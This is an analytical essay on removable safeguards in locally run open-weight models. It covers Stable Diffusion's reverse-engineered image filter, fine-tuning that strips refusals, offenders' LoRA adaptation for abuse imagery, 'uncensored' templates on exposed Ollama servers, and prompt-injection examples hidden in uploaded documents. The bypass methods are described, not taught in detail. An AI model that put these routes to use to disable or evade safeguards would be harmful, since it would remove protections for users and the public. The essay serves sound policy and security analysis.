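# Removable guardrails on locally run open-weight AI models: whom they protect and from whom

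## Where a safeguard sits and who can switch it off

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on without an account or the developer's knowledge. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight.

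Developers often fit these models with safeguards, as they do closed models, which users can reach only through a company's website, app or programming interface. Some of these safeguards are wrapper guardrails, which sit in the software around the model: input filters, output filters and standing instructions about how to behave. Whoever runs the software can switch a wrapper guardrail off, but it can still be useful because that person is often not the user and may not want to switch it off. Whom the guardrail protects, and from whom, depends on the setting.

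Who can switch off a safeguard matters more now that open-weight models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. The institute warned that today's best hacking abilities might become available without the same safeguards.

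### Running a model on one's own machine

Local deployment means running a model on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls. It requires the model's weights, which come as one or more files, and an inference tool, which is software that loads and runs them, such as Ollama, llama.cpp, LM Studio or vLLM. Loading a model typically means setting aside enough of the computer's memory to hold the weights, according to LM Studio's *Run an LLM locally*.

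Memory is therefore the main constraint, and smaller models need relatively little of it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two gpt-oss models has 20.9 billion weights in a 12.8 GiB file and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. OpenAI reached that size by storing most of the weights at about four bits each. A newer model, Inkling 2 Mini, which the start-up Thinking Machines released on 20 November 2026, has 26.4 billion weights and takes up about 20 GB. It is intended for Apple computers with at least 32 GB of memory, as 葉 (2026) reported in *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算*. The model is capable for its size. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, described it producing a flight simulator during a flight.

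Once downloaded, a model can run without an internet connection. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* tells users that nothing they type into a chat with a downloaded model leaves the device. This privacy is the attraction for a hospital or a law firm, but it also means that the developer cannot see what anyone does with the model.

The inference tool splits a prompt into short pieces called tokens and runs them through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in that loop inspects the answer. If a harmful request fails, either the weights made a refusal likely or somebody added a separate check.

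### One request and three places to stop it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a program that steals saved passwords. Safeguards in the hosting service, the surrounding software and the model's weights can each block the request, and different people may be able to remove each one.

If the model runs on a company's servers, each request usually comes from an account. The company can log the request, notice similar ones from the same account, and close the account. It can also change the model for everybody at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its larger open-weight model,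 which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

Only the host can switch off controls such as accounts and bans, though a user may evade them. The host need not be the developer, since a company can offer someone else's open-weight model as a service, and that company then controls the accounts and bans. A downloaded model file doesn't include these controls, so nobody has to remove them.

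Wrapper guardrails sit closer to the model. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists toxicity, personal data and signs of an attack among what an input filter checks for. An output filter may also compare the answer with the documents it is supposed to be based on. Some filters are guard models, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. The standing instruction is a cruder guardrail, a block of text that the software places before each prompt.

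All these safeguards belong to the deployer, the person or organisation that runs a model and offers it to others, or to the user where there is no deployer. Removing them takes no knowledge of machine learning. In Ollama, for instance, the standing instruction is in a text file that the user can write. Often there is nothing to remove, because a filter that a developer publishes as a separate program has no effect until somebody installs it.

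The remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Given the request for a password stealer, a model trained this way assigns a high probability to the opening words of a refusal. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests. It also filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the training data to reduce how much of it the models learned.

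Both measures remain in place when a user discards the wrapper, and both are included in every copy of the file. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that fine-tuning can remove good behaviour as well as add it, and that the model layer belongs to the provider when the model is hosted and to the deployer when the weights are open.

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes little work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) estimates that current fine-tuned defences can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that the most resistant defences have withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by outside testers, a step being one small adjustment of the weights. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.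 Restoring knowledge that never entered the weights is harder than removing a refusal. With a closed model, an attacker normally has no access to the weights and has to rely on jailbreaks, prompts written to get past the safeguards, which the host can monitor.

### One output filter in three settings

Take a single output filter, one that withholds instructions for self-harm and dangerous doses of medicines, and install it in three places.

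A student who runs Inkling 2 Mini on a laptop may be glad to have the filter on, since models sometimes produce harmful text that nobody asked for. But she controls the laptop, so she can turn the filter off whenever it blocks an answer she wants. The filter therefore protects her from the model's mistakes but can't stop her from using the model to harm others.

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot for its patients. It has good reason to prefer a downloaded model, because most cloud services require patient data to go to outside servers, which may breach a hospital's security policy or American health privacy law, according to the review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*. The review also cites Japanese hospitals that already run models on internal servers to help with medical documentation. For *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*,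 researchers built a chatbot on Qwen3-14B, a downloadable model, to collect a patient's history before the doctor's appointment, and tested it on simulated patients with 66 standardised cases.

The same output filter is much harder to remove in such a chatbot, because the clinic's technical staff control it and patients cannot reach the software behind the chat window. The filter can therefore block an answer to a patient in crisis who asks about lethal doses, as well as catch a wrong dose that the model produces unprompted. But the clinic has to supply the filter. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some developers and businesses will need to add safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

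On the developer's own hosted service, the filter applies to customers the developer has never met, a few of whom want the withheld answer in order to hurt someone. The developer controls the filter and can ban the accounts of users who keep trying to get that answer.

| Setting | Who controls the filter | Whom it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's laptop | The student | The student | No one; it catches only the model's mistakes |
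| Clinic's patient chatbot | The clinic's technical staff | Patients | Patients who might harm themselves, and the model's mistakes |
| Developer's hosted service | The developer | Users and the wider public | Users who seek harmful answers |

A poisoner who runs a model on his own laptop belongs in the same row as the student. The clinic's filter doesn't affect him, and neither does the developer's if he can download the model he wants.

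The clinic also faces attackers who never use the chat window. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or image, and a model that reads it may obey them. A referral letter that a patient uploads could contain a hidden instruction to leave an allergy out of the model's summary, and neither the patient nor the clinic would know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) charts developer-reported success rates for such attacks on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates fell over that period but remained relatively high. The output filter in this example would not catch the missing allergy, because it checks answers for dangerous instructions. An input filter that scans uploaded documents might catch the hidden instruction. Here the clinic and its patients both want the safeguard to work,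 so it hardly matters that the clinic could remove it.

### Two views of a filter that users can disable

Nobody in this debate thinks that a wrapper can restrain the person running it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable, as do the UK AI Security Institute and Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute. People disagree, partly as a matter of emphasis, about how much credit a filter deserves despite this.

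Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer. The list covers only safeguards that apply to open-weight releases and that users cannot trivially disable. It excludes output filters because users can easily turn them off, and because closed models use them too, so filters raise no problem specific to open weights. The exclusion reflects a choice about where new research should go. Casper and colleagues still call filters "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models", and they count the guard models that some developers publish with their releases as meaningful contributions.

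The difference between trivial and non-trivial removal is smaller than it looks, though. Casper and colleagues themselves say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this onerous. Removal that takes a few minutes and tens of dollars is not very onerous. At present, refusal training's main advantage over a filter is that removing it requires some technical skill and a set of suitable examples.

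In an August 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute includes filters in its toolkit and says that safeguards outside the model can prevent accidental harm, stop harmful use by unsophisticated actors, and give developers something to build into their products. It rates two other measures as most important, curating the training data and auditing a model with full access to its weights. It describes its ratings of the whole toolkit as its researchers' best guesses.

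The accident claim depends only on people leaving the filter on, and the student has no reason to turn it off until it blocks answers she needs for her coursework. The claim about developers is plausible too, at least for a deployer like the clinic, which has patients to look after and a reputation to lose. It is weaker for a deployer whose customers are paying for a chatbot without limits.

The claim about unsophisticated actors is the weakest. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though they worry about highly motivated users. Their expectation seems right, but skill matters less once one skilled person has removed the safeguards and shared the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and a novice may find one of these as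 easy to download as the original.

How useful a removable filter is therefore depends largely on whether people leave it on after the model's release, whether companies keep it in their products, and how soon someone shares a copy without it.

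## Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. The start-up Stability AI gave researchers access on 10 August 2022 and let anyone download the weights from 22 August. OpenAI's comparable generator, DALL·E, was available only through the company's own service. Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer with 6 GB of graphics memory, according to *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022).

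Stability AI's public release came with a wrapper guardrail, an output filter that replaced sexual pictures with a black square. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers' version lacked the filter, which was added to the code only three days before the public release. Anyone who ran the model on their own machine could delete the check. Boykis described the downloaded model as having no filter, only a list of misuses in its documentation.

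### How the filter judged a picture

The filter checked only the finished picture, not the user's prompt. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and its training brings the embeddings of pictures and matching captions closer together. The embedding of a dog photograph is therefore close to that of "a photo of a dog" and far from that of "a bowl of soup". This let developers describe forbidden content in words and have the software compare pictures with the description.

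The filter had no documentation, so Rando and colleagues worked out the procedure from the public code:

1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the prompt.
2. Before the user sees the picture, CLIP turns it into an embedding.
3. The filter calculates how similar that embedding is to each of 17 stored embeddings, which stand for 17 forbidden concepts.
4. Each concept has its own threshold. If the picture exceeds any one of them, the user gets a black square.

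The third step uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings pictured as arrows. For a picture's embedding v and a concept's embedding c, it equals (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖), which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The filter also stored three more concepts, which turned out to describe children. When a picture came close to one of them, the filter became stricter by lowering the 17 thresholds (by 0.01 in the code that Boykis reproduced). To use invented numbers, a picture that scored 0.195 against a threshold of 0.20 would normally pass, but the filter would black it out if it also resembled one of these three concepts.

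### What the hidden concepts covered

Stability AI's release included the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words much as an attacker recovers a weak password, by running long lists of likely words through CLIP and looking for embeddings that matched the stored ones. They found exact matches for 15 concepts and near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex.

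None of the filter's blocked concepts covered violence or gore, and in tests it did nothing to stop violent pictures, even of children. The filter was stricter about pictures of children, but only in lowering its thresholds for sexual concepts. The software also put no limits on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time. Some sexual pictures got through too, although the filter was meant to block them.

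The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, it blacked out 8 of 15 images. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts. The filter also blocked Boykis's picture of dolphins. Boykis got a message that the software might have detected unsuitable content, with a suggestion to try another prompt, but no explanation of which concept the dolphins had resembled.

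The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. That aim is reasonable, but hiding them made work harder for honest developers. A company building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion, for example, would want to keep out gore as well as nudity. The release includes no warning that the "safety filter" covers only nudity and sex, so the company might not know to add a second filter for violence. It also could not easily fix false alarms, because it would not know which concept had caused them.

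Keeping the list secret didn't stop determined people. Rando and colleagues recovered it, and they later learned that a plain version was already in an online repository belonging to LAION, the group behind the training data, though nothing in the Stable Diffusion release pointed to it. People who wanted forbidden images didn't need the list anyway, since they could remove the whole filter. The secrecy mostly hurt people who wanted the filter to work.

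### Who gained from leaving it on

The filter did protect people who did not want sexual pictures. If someone asked for a beach scene and the model generated a nude, they would see a black square. Like the student with the self-harm filter, this user had good reason to leave the check in place, at least until it started blocking harmless images, such as pictures of dolphins.

The filter had more effect in an app whose operator kept it on. As with the clinic's chatbot, customers could not switch it off, so it also applied to those trying to make sexual pictures. It protected the other customers and the operator's reputation. The licences of some later image models require a filter or an equivalent check, but in 2022 keeping the filter on was mainly the operator's choice.

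It is less clear how well the filter protected its users. Rando and colleagues concluded that it was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards. Their tests were illustrative, so they don't give an overall rate of missed images or false alarms. The filter was probably good enough to spare an adult hobbyist most unwanted nudity, but the children's drawing app would have needed a better one.

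Neither kind of protection extended to people who appeared in pictures that somebody else made at home.

### Abuse images and how the Internet Watch Foundation counts them

The best long-running evidence on this harm comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity legally permitted to view and assess child sexual abuse images. Its analysts have monitored AI-generated material since early 2023. The charity's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems, its term for open-weight models, the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate such images.

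Many offenders not only remove the filter but also fine-tune a model on abuse images. They often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. An ordinary home computer is enough to do this, and the files are easy to share. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 adapted models, some of them trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Offenders can use images of abuse that ended years ago to make new images of these victims.

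The foundation publishes several counts, which measure different things.

| What the analysts or children reported | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 (implied) | 4,512 or 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports to the foundation that contained such material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

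Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The increase implies a 2024 total of about 7,000, nearly all of it still images. Videos rose from almost none to 3,443 in 2025, so the number of stills must have fallen by about a third. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that did not involve AI.

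The number of stills found then rose again. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that the foundation found 6,310 in the first six months of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it gave for all of 2025. The 2026 figure excludes videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. Subtracting the videos from the March total gives 4,586 stills for 2025 instead of 4,512, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

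The size of the increase depends on what is counted. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) covers the same year as the 14% rise but counts reports containing AI material, and one report can lead to many images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that its image figures do not necessarily represent unique individuals, since some creators generate large sets of images of the same child. A few prolific creators could therefore shift a half-year total, which may partly explain why the number of stills fell and then jumped.

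All these counts leave out material that the analysts never see, such as files on offline computers or in encrypted networks. They may also miss AI images that look like photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation says its experts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. The true amount is therefore almost certainly larger than the totals, but the totals are a poor guide to how fast it is growing. I would put the most weight on the increase in videos from 13 to 3,443, because no plausible change in counting could explain it.

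### Fake intimate images of real people

People also use adapted models to make sexual images of adults without their consent. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two model-sharing sites for models adapted to depict a particular person. They found almost 35,000, mostly built on Stable Diffusion or the newer Flux models, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

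The study shows that people could easily find such models, but it doesn't show how many women were depicted without consent. Some people who downloaded a model of an actress may have made no images with it, or none that were sexual, although many of the models' descriptions signalled a sexual purpose.

Evidence from victims has the opposite weakness, because victims seldom know which tool made the images. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may come from ordinary photo editing. Others may come from "nudification" apps, which produce a fake nude from a clothed photograph. If such an app runs on a company's server, the company decides whether to filter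 the results, and it does not want to block the fake nudes it sells.

### What the figures can show about the filter

These numbers do not show how much harm resulted from users being able to delete the filter. Measuring that would require a comparison group of people who had the same downloadable model with a filter they could not remove, and no such group exists. The totals also include the output of every kind of AI generator, and offenders can often strip out the data that would identify the model.

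The closest comparison is offenders' own choice between local and hosted models. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen dark web users advise one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try to use them for this purpose. These users cite surveillance, stored data and the risk of being traced, so they worry about the company's records at least as much as its filters. Downloading a model gave them privacy, the ability to fine-tune it and freedom from the filter, and the evidence cannot show how much each mattered. The evidence also comes from communities that prize anonymity, so it may not apply well to people who offend more casually.

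Still, the figures show that the narrow list of concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter cannot explain why it failed to stop these offenders, because sexual images of children were what it treated most strictly. Adding violence to the list and documenting it properly would not have protected the children in these images, though those changes would have helped the children's drawing app.

It is unclear whether the filter deterred less determined people. Some curious users presumably saw a black square and gave up, but the foundation's figures count abuse images, so they cannot show how many people did this.

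### Cleaning the training data

Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI then tried this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, using an automatic classifier to remove adult pictures before training. The classifier was set so strictly that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and Stability AI loosened it for version 2.1 two weeks later.

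A user cannot delete this safeguard, because it consists of something missing from the model's weights. Removing adult content from the training data can also make it harder to produce child sexual abuse images, because a model that has learned about children and about sex separately may be able to combine the two. OpenAI later took the same approach when it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss.

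But Stability AI could not recall the first Stable Diffusion, so people could keep using and sharing it. Fine-tuning can also restore some of what the cleaning removed, and the offenders on the dark web forums already had the images and the skill to do that. Cleaning therefore seems most useful against people who would use a model as they found it. Getting round it requires some model training, which getting round the output filter does not. This is a real gain, but a smaller one now that others share finished add-on files.

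### A UK offence aimed at the adapted model

British law instead punishes people for the adapted model itself. AI-generated child abuse images were already illegal to make, possess or distribute in the UK, but the models offenders had tuned to produce them were not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains an offence of making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating such images, or of possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to include a small add-on file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

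The offence does not depend on whether the original model had a filter. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. A hobbyist who deleted Stable Diffusion's filter to draw adult nudes would also seem to fall outside the offence, because he would not have adapted anything to make images of children. An internet service that unknowingly stores an illegal model for a user has a defence if it removes the model promptly once it knows, which gives model-sharing sites a reason to act on complaints.

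The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess such models for testing and other purposes. The Internet Watch Foundation hopes to use powers like these to check models before release. If it can, developers would learn about a weakness while they could still retrain the model, which an output filter would not let them do.

The offence may not yet be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of its provisions start only when ministers set a date. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists provisions on tools for making fake intimate images in the first batch, which began on 29 June, but does not mention the offence on child abuse image generators. On 25 August the official text still marked that offence as not in force. In October, according to InternetUA, a government representative described the models as already banned. Either the offence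 had started by then, or the representative meant a ban that Parliament had passed but ministers had not yet brought into force.

The law on fake images of adults has changed faster. Creating one without consent became an offence on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police guidance on the offences that cover nudification tools.

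Unlike the filter, these offences are meant to protect the people in the pictures, and the person running the model cannot remove them. But police have to find the model first, and an adapted model on an offline computer is as hard for them to detect as it is for Stability AI. The law is therefore likely to work best against people who sell or share models and the sites that host them.

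## Ollama and the servers left open to the internet

The most popular tools for running text models on one's own computer come without a content filter, unlike Stable Diffusion, which came with one that users could delete. The tools do have settings that control who can reach the model. Thousands of owners have opened their models to the whole internet, and the people most at risk are often the owners.

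### What the tools include by default

Ollama, llama.cpp, LM Studio and vLLM can each run as a server, a program that waits for requests from other programs. A chat window, a code editor or a clinic's record system can send the server a prompt and get an answer back, so several programs can share one copy of a model.

Organisations run models this way for privacy, control over costs and ownership of their data, according to eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34*. The owner pays for hardware and electricity instead of a fee for each request, and the model works offline. Installing one of these tools doesn't guarantee privacy, though, because Ollama also offers models that run on remote servers. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the company does not see prompts to local models, and it processes prompts to hosted ones without storing them.

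Good figures for how many people use these tools are hard to find. Ollama had more than 171,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). *Bleeding Llama* (2026), from the security company Cyera, reports 100 million downloads of Ollama from Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software packages. Ollama is clearly popular, but neither figure counts users. A star is only a bookmark, and one company's automated systems can download the same package thousands of times.

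None of the four tools has a content filter among its server settings, so unless the owner adds one, only the model's refusal training applies. Ollama's library includes guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard, and llama.cpp's *Security Policy* recommends screening risky inputs, for example with models that detect prompt injection. An owner who downloads a guard model also needs software that passes every prompt through it.

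The tools don't require a password by default either. LM Studio's *Authentication* describes its optional access keys, and llama.cpp and vLLM also have them. Ollama requires no login for its local server, and an owner who wants one has to put another program in front of it.

The missing password matters little while the server accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, because a stranger would have to get into that computer before sending the model a prompt. Ollama and LM Studio have this restriction by default, as does llama.cpp, according to its *README.md*. vLLM's *Security*, however, advises owners to set up a firewall, because some of the software vLLM depends on may accept connections from any machine that can reach it.

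An owner who suspects that strangers have been using the model may also have little record of what they did. By default, vLLM logs connections but not the content of requests or answers, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*.

### How a private server becomes a public one

Suppose a small law firm runs a model on an office computer to summarise contracts, and a partner wants to let staff use it from home. She changes one setting so the server accepts requests from other machines. People do this for ordinary reasons. LM Studio's *Serve on Local Network* mentions sharing a model among several people and using a powerful computer's model from a weaker one.

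If the office router blocks connections from outside, only machines in the office can now reach the model. But if the router lets them through, or if the firm has rented a cloud server with a public address, anyone on the internet can reach it without a password, unless the partner has also added a login. They can find the server even if the firm never shares its address. The security company UpGuard points out that anonymous outsiders can detect an exposed llama.cpp server and start using it.

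The security companies Censys and SentinelOne, the latter through its research arm SentinelLABS, scanned the internet for open Ollama servers over 293 days. Their joint study, *Silent Brothers*, came out in January 2026 and reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. A host is roughly one machine with an internet address, but home connections often change address, so the study may have counted some machines more than once.

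Many of the hosts soon disappeared, and 36% of all hosts appeared in the scans only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. This smaller group is a better guide to how many servers a stranger could rely on.

The open servers were in homes as well as data centres. When SentinelLABS grouped hosts by broad type of infrastructure, the largest cloud companies had 32% and telecom or home networks had another 32%. It could not identify the network type of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. China had about 30% of all hosts and the United States just over 20%, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. Location affects who can fix the problem, because a cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but often nobody outside the household can shut down a home computer.

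### Why the counts differ so much

Other scans give very different totals.

| Date | Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, one day | Censys | All Ollama hosts | 21,100 |
| September 2025, one day | Censys | Hosts left after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| September 2025 | Censys | Hosts that answered a test question | 1,500 |
| January 2026, over 293 days | SentinelLABS and Censys | All Ollama hosts | 175,108 |
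| January 2026, over 293 days | SentinelLABS and Censys | Hosts seen more than 100 times | about 23,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera | Exposed Ollama servers | about 300,000 |

The three lowest figures come from Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025). Censys noticed that many hosts on Amazon's network were running dozens of unrelated services. It took these for honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Removing every host with more than 45 services halved the total. Censys then sent two harmless questions to the remaining hosts, and only about one in seven answered either. Some of the others may have been too slow to reply in time.

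Cyera's advisory doesn't explain how the company arrived at 300,000, so the table can't show whether the number of open servers is growing. It does suggest that at least about ten thousand are open on any given day, and perhaps many more.

### The 201 hosts with guardrails switched off

SentinelLABS also looked at the standing instructions on the hosts it found. At least 201 of the 175,108 hosts (0.11%) used a standard "uncensored" template, which explicitly removes the model's safety guardrails.

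The study can't show that removing safeguards is rare, and SentinelLABS itself calls 201 a lower bound. The researchers could count an instruction only if the server revealed it to outsiders, and they counted standardised templates, so they could have missed an owner who wrote an instruction from scratch. They would also have missed many people using stripped copies, which don't need the instruction because somebody removed the model's refusals before redistributing it.

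The study's count of 175,108 hosts leaves out everyone who runs a model privately with Ollama's default setting, which hides the server from scans. People who open their servers may differ from those who don't. Someone who wants a model for a crime has a good reason to stay hidden, which would make the true share higher. But hobbyists who like to experiment may be more likely both to open a server and to try an uncensored template, which would make it lower.

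Decoys may also have inflated the total. If half the hosts were decoys, as Censys estimated for its one-day count, the share would double to 0.23%. But this would still be the share of open servers with a visible template, not the share of users who remove safeguards.

A template also may not stop every refusal, because it leaves the model's refusal training in place. The 201 hosts do show that people reuse ready-made instructions to try to prevent refusals.

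### What strangers can do with an open server

A stranger who finds the law firm's server can use the model for free. SentinelLABS points to spam, phishing emails and disinformation as likely uses, since these need large amounts of text. The firm would pay for the electricity, and its staff would probably notice the model slowing down. SecurityWeek mentions a Pillar Security report on someone who has already profited from hijacking more than 30 language models.

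The people who receive the spam are also at risk, but the open server adds only a little to that risk because a spammer could download the same model and run it himself. Using the firm's server saves him the cost of hardware and makes him harder to trace.

The firm's clients have more to lose. If the firm has connected the model to a system that searches its contracts, a stranger who reached that system could ask for a summary of a client's dispute, and the model would probably provide one because the request looks harmless. SentinelLABS saw combinations of models suggesting that some hosts did this kind of document search, but did not establish how many held private files. Some servers clearly have sensitive uses. When Censys asked the open servers about their purpose, many replies mentioned helping people with their mental health.

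Tools could make an intrusion worse. Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as opening a file or running a program. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, internet exposure and weak authentication the most severe risk it found. The 48% figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama reports tool calling as an ability of the model, and a separate program normally carries out the action. Many of these hosts may have had a model that could use tools but no tools for a stranger to exploit.

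In May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw, which it named Bleeding Llama, in versions of Ollama before 0.17.1. The flaw exposed private data even on servers without tools or document search. Without logging in, an attacker could upload a malformed model file and get back parts of the server's memory. According to *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, these could include passwords for other services and other people's ongoing conversations with the model. At the law firm, a stranger might have read a contract while a colleague was having it summarised.

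SentinelLABS had warned in January that a single flaw could affect a large share of the hosts at once, because so many ran the same few models in the same compressed format. Bleeding Llama was this kind of shared flaw, but it was in Ollama's own code.

Cyera also wrote that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. Ollama's documentation, the NVD entry and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* all contradict this. Cyera may have meant the packaged version on Docker Hub, which people often set up to accept outside connections. With the documented default setting, an outsider could not have reached the law firm's server to use the flaw. The partner exposed her clients' data when she changed that setting, probably without thinking of it as a safeguard.

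### Which measures would help the firm

The most effective step is to close the server to the internet again. This stops strangers from using the model and from exploiting Bleeding Llama, without limiting what the firm's own staff can ask. Staff working from home could connect through a private network.

Closing the server also protects against flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The firm could remove Bleeding Llama by updating Ollama, but updates don't always arrive in time. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, described ten flaws in llama.cpp, five of which still had no fix when they checked on 1 June. Two of those five were serious and affected llama.cpp's server. Volunteers maintain llama.cpp, and their security policy advises against running the server on an untrusted network.

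A second measure is to require a login, but this can fail. vLLM's optional key covers only some of the ways to reach the server, and its security guide warns that a stranger can run the model through others without a key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a further flaw, which came to light in June 2026, that let callers skip the key even where it applied. vLLM's guide recommends putting a separate program in front of the server that admits only approved kinds of request and does its own login check.

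A login also doesn't help when the attack comes through someone who has already logged in. Corona (2026) reported such an attack on llama.cpp's web interface in July. Depending on which tools the owner had enabled, an attacker could run commands on the computer or steal data. A key made no difference if the victim's browser already had it. Owners could reduce the risk by leaving the tools off, requiring the user to approve each action, or running the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to the rest of the machine. llama.cpp asks for approval by default, but users can turn this off.

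Limits on tools wouldn't stop a spammer, who only wants text, but they would reduce the damage from an instruction hidden in a contract from the other side's lawyers. Closing the server to outsiders wouldn't help there, because the firm's own staff would open the contract.

A content filter protects less against strangers than these measures do. It might block some requests for phishing emails, and a filter built to detect prompt injection might catch the instruction in the contract. But it would probably allow a request to summarise a client's case, and it would not stop Bleeding Llama, because that attack doesn't involve prompting the model.

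The filter's location also matters. If the firm builds it into the chat program that staff use, a stranger who contacts the server directly bypasses it. Likewise, the output filter on the clinic's patient chatbot is hard to avoid only as long as outsiders can't reach the server behind it. If the clinic leaves that server open, anyone who finds it can use the model without the filter, even though nobody at the clinic has switched the filter off.

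### Safeguards for owners who want them

The partner could undo all these measures in a few minutes, but they are still worth having because they guard against strangers who do not control the firm's computer. She has no more reason to remove them than to leave the office unlocked at night, provided she knows what they do.

That makes the default settings important, because an owner who wants protection may not know that a server needs a login once other machines can reach it. The tools could require a login whenever an owner opens the server to a network, and let experts turn it off. This would inconvenience people whose existing programs connect without a key, but it would have protected owners like the partner, who only wanted to let her staff work from home.

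Closing the server to the internet and requiring a login would protect its owner from strangers, but would not stop an owner who intends harm, such as the poisoner with a model on his own laptop.

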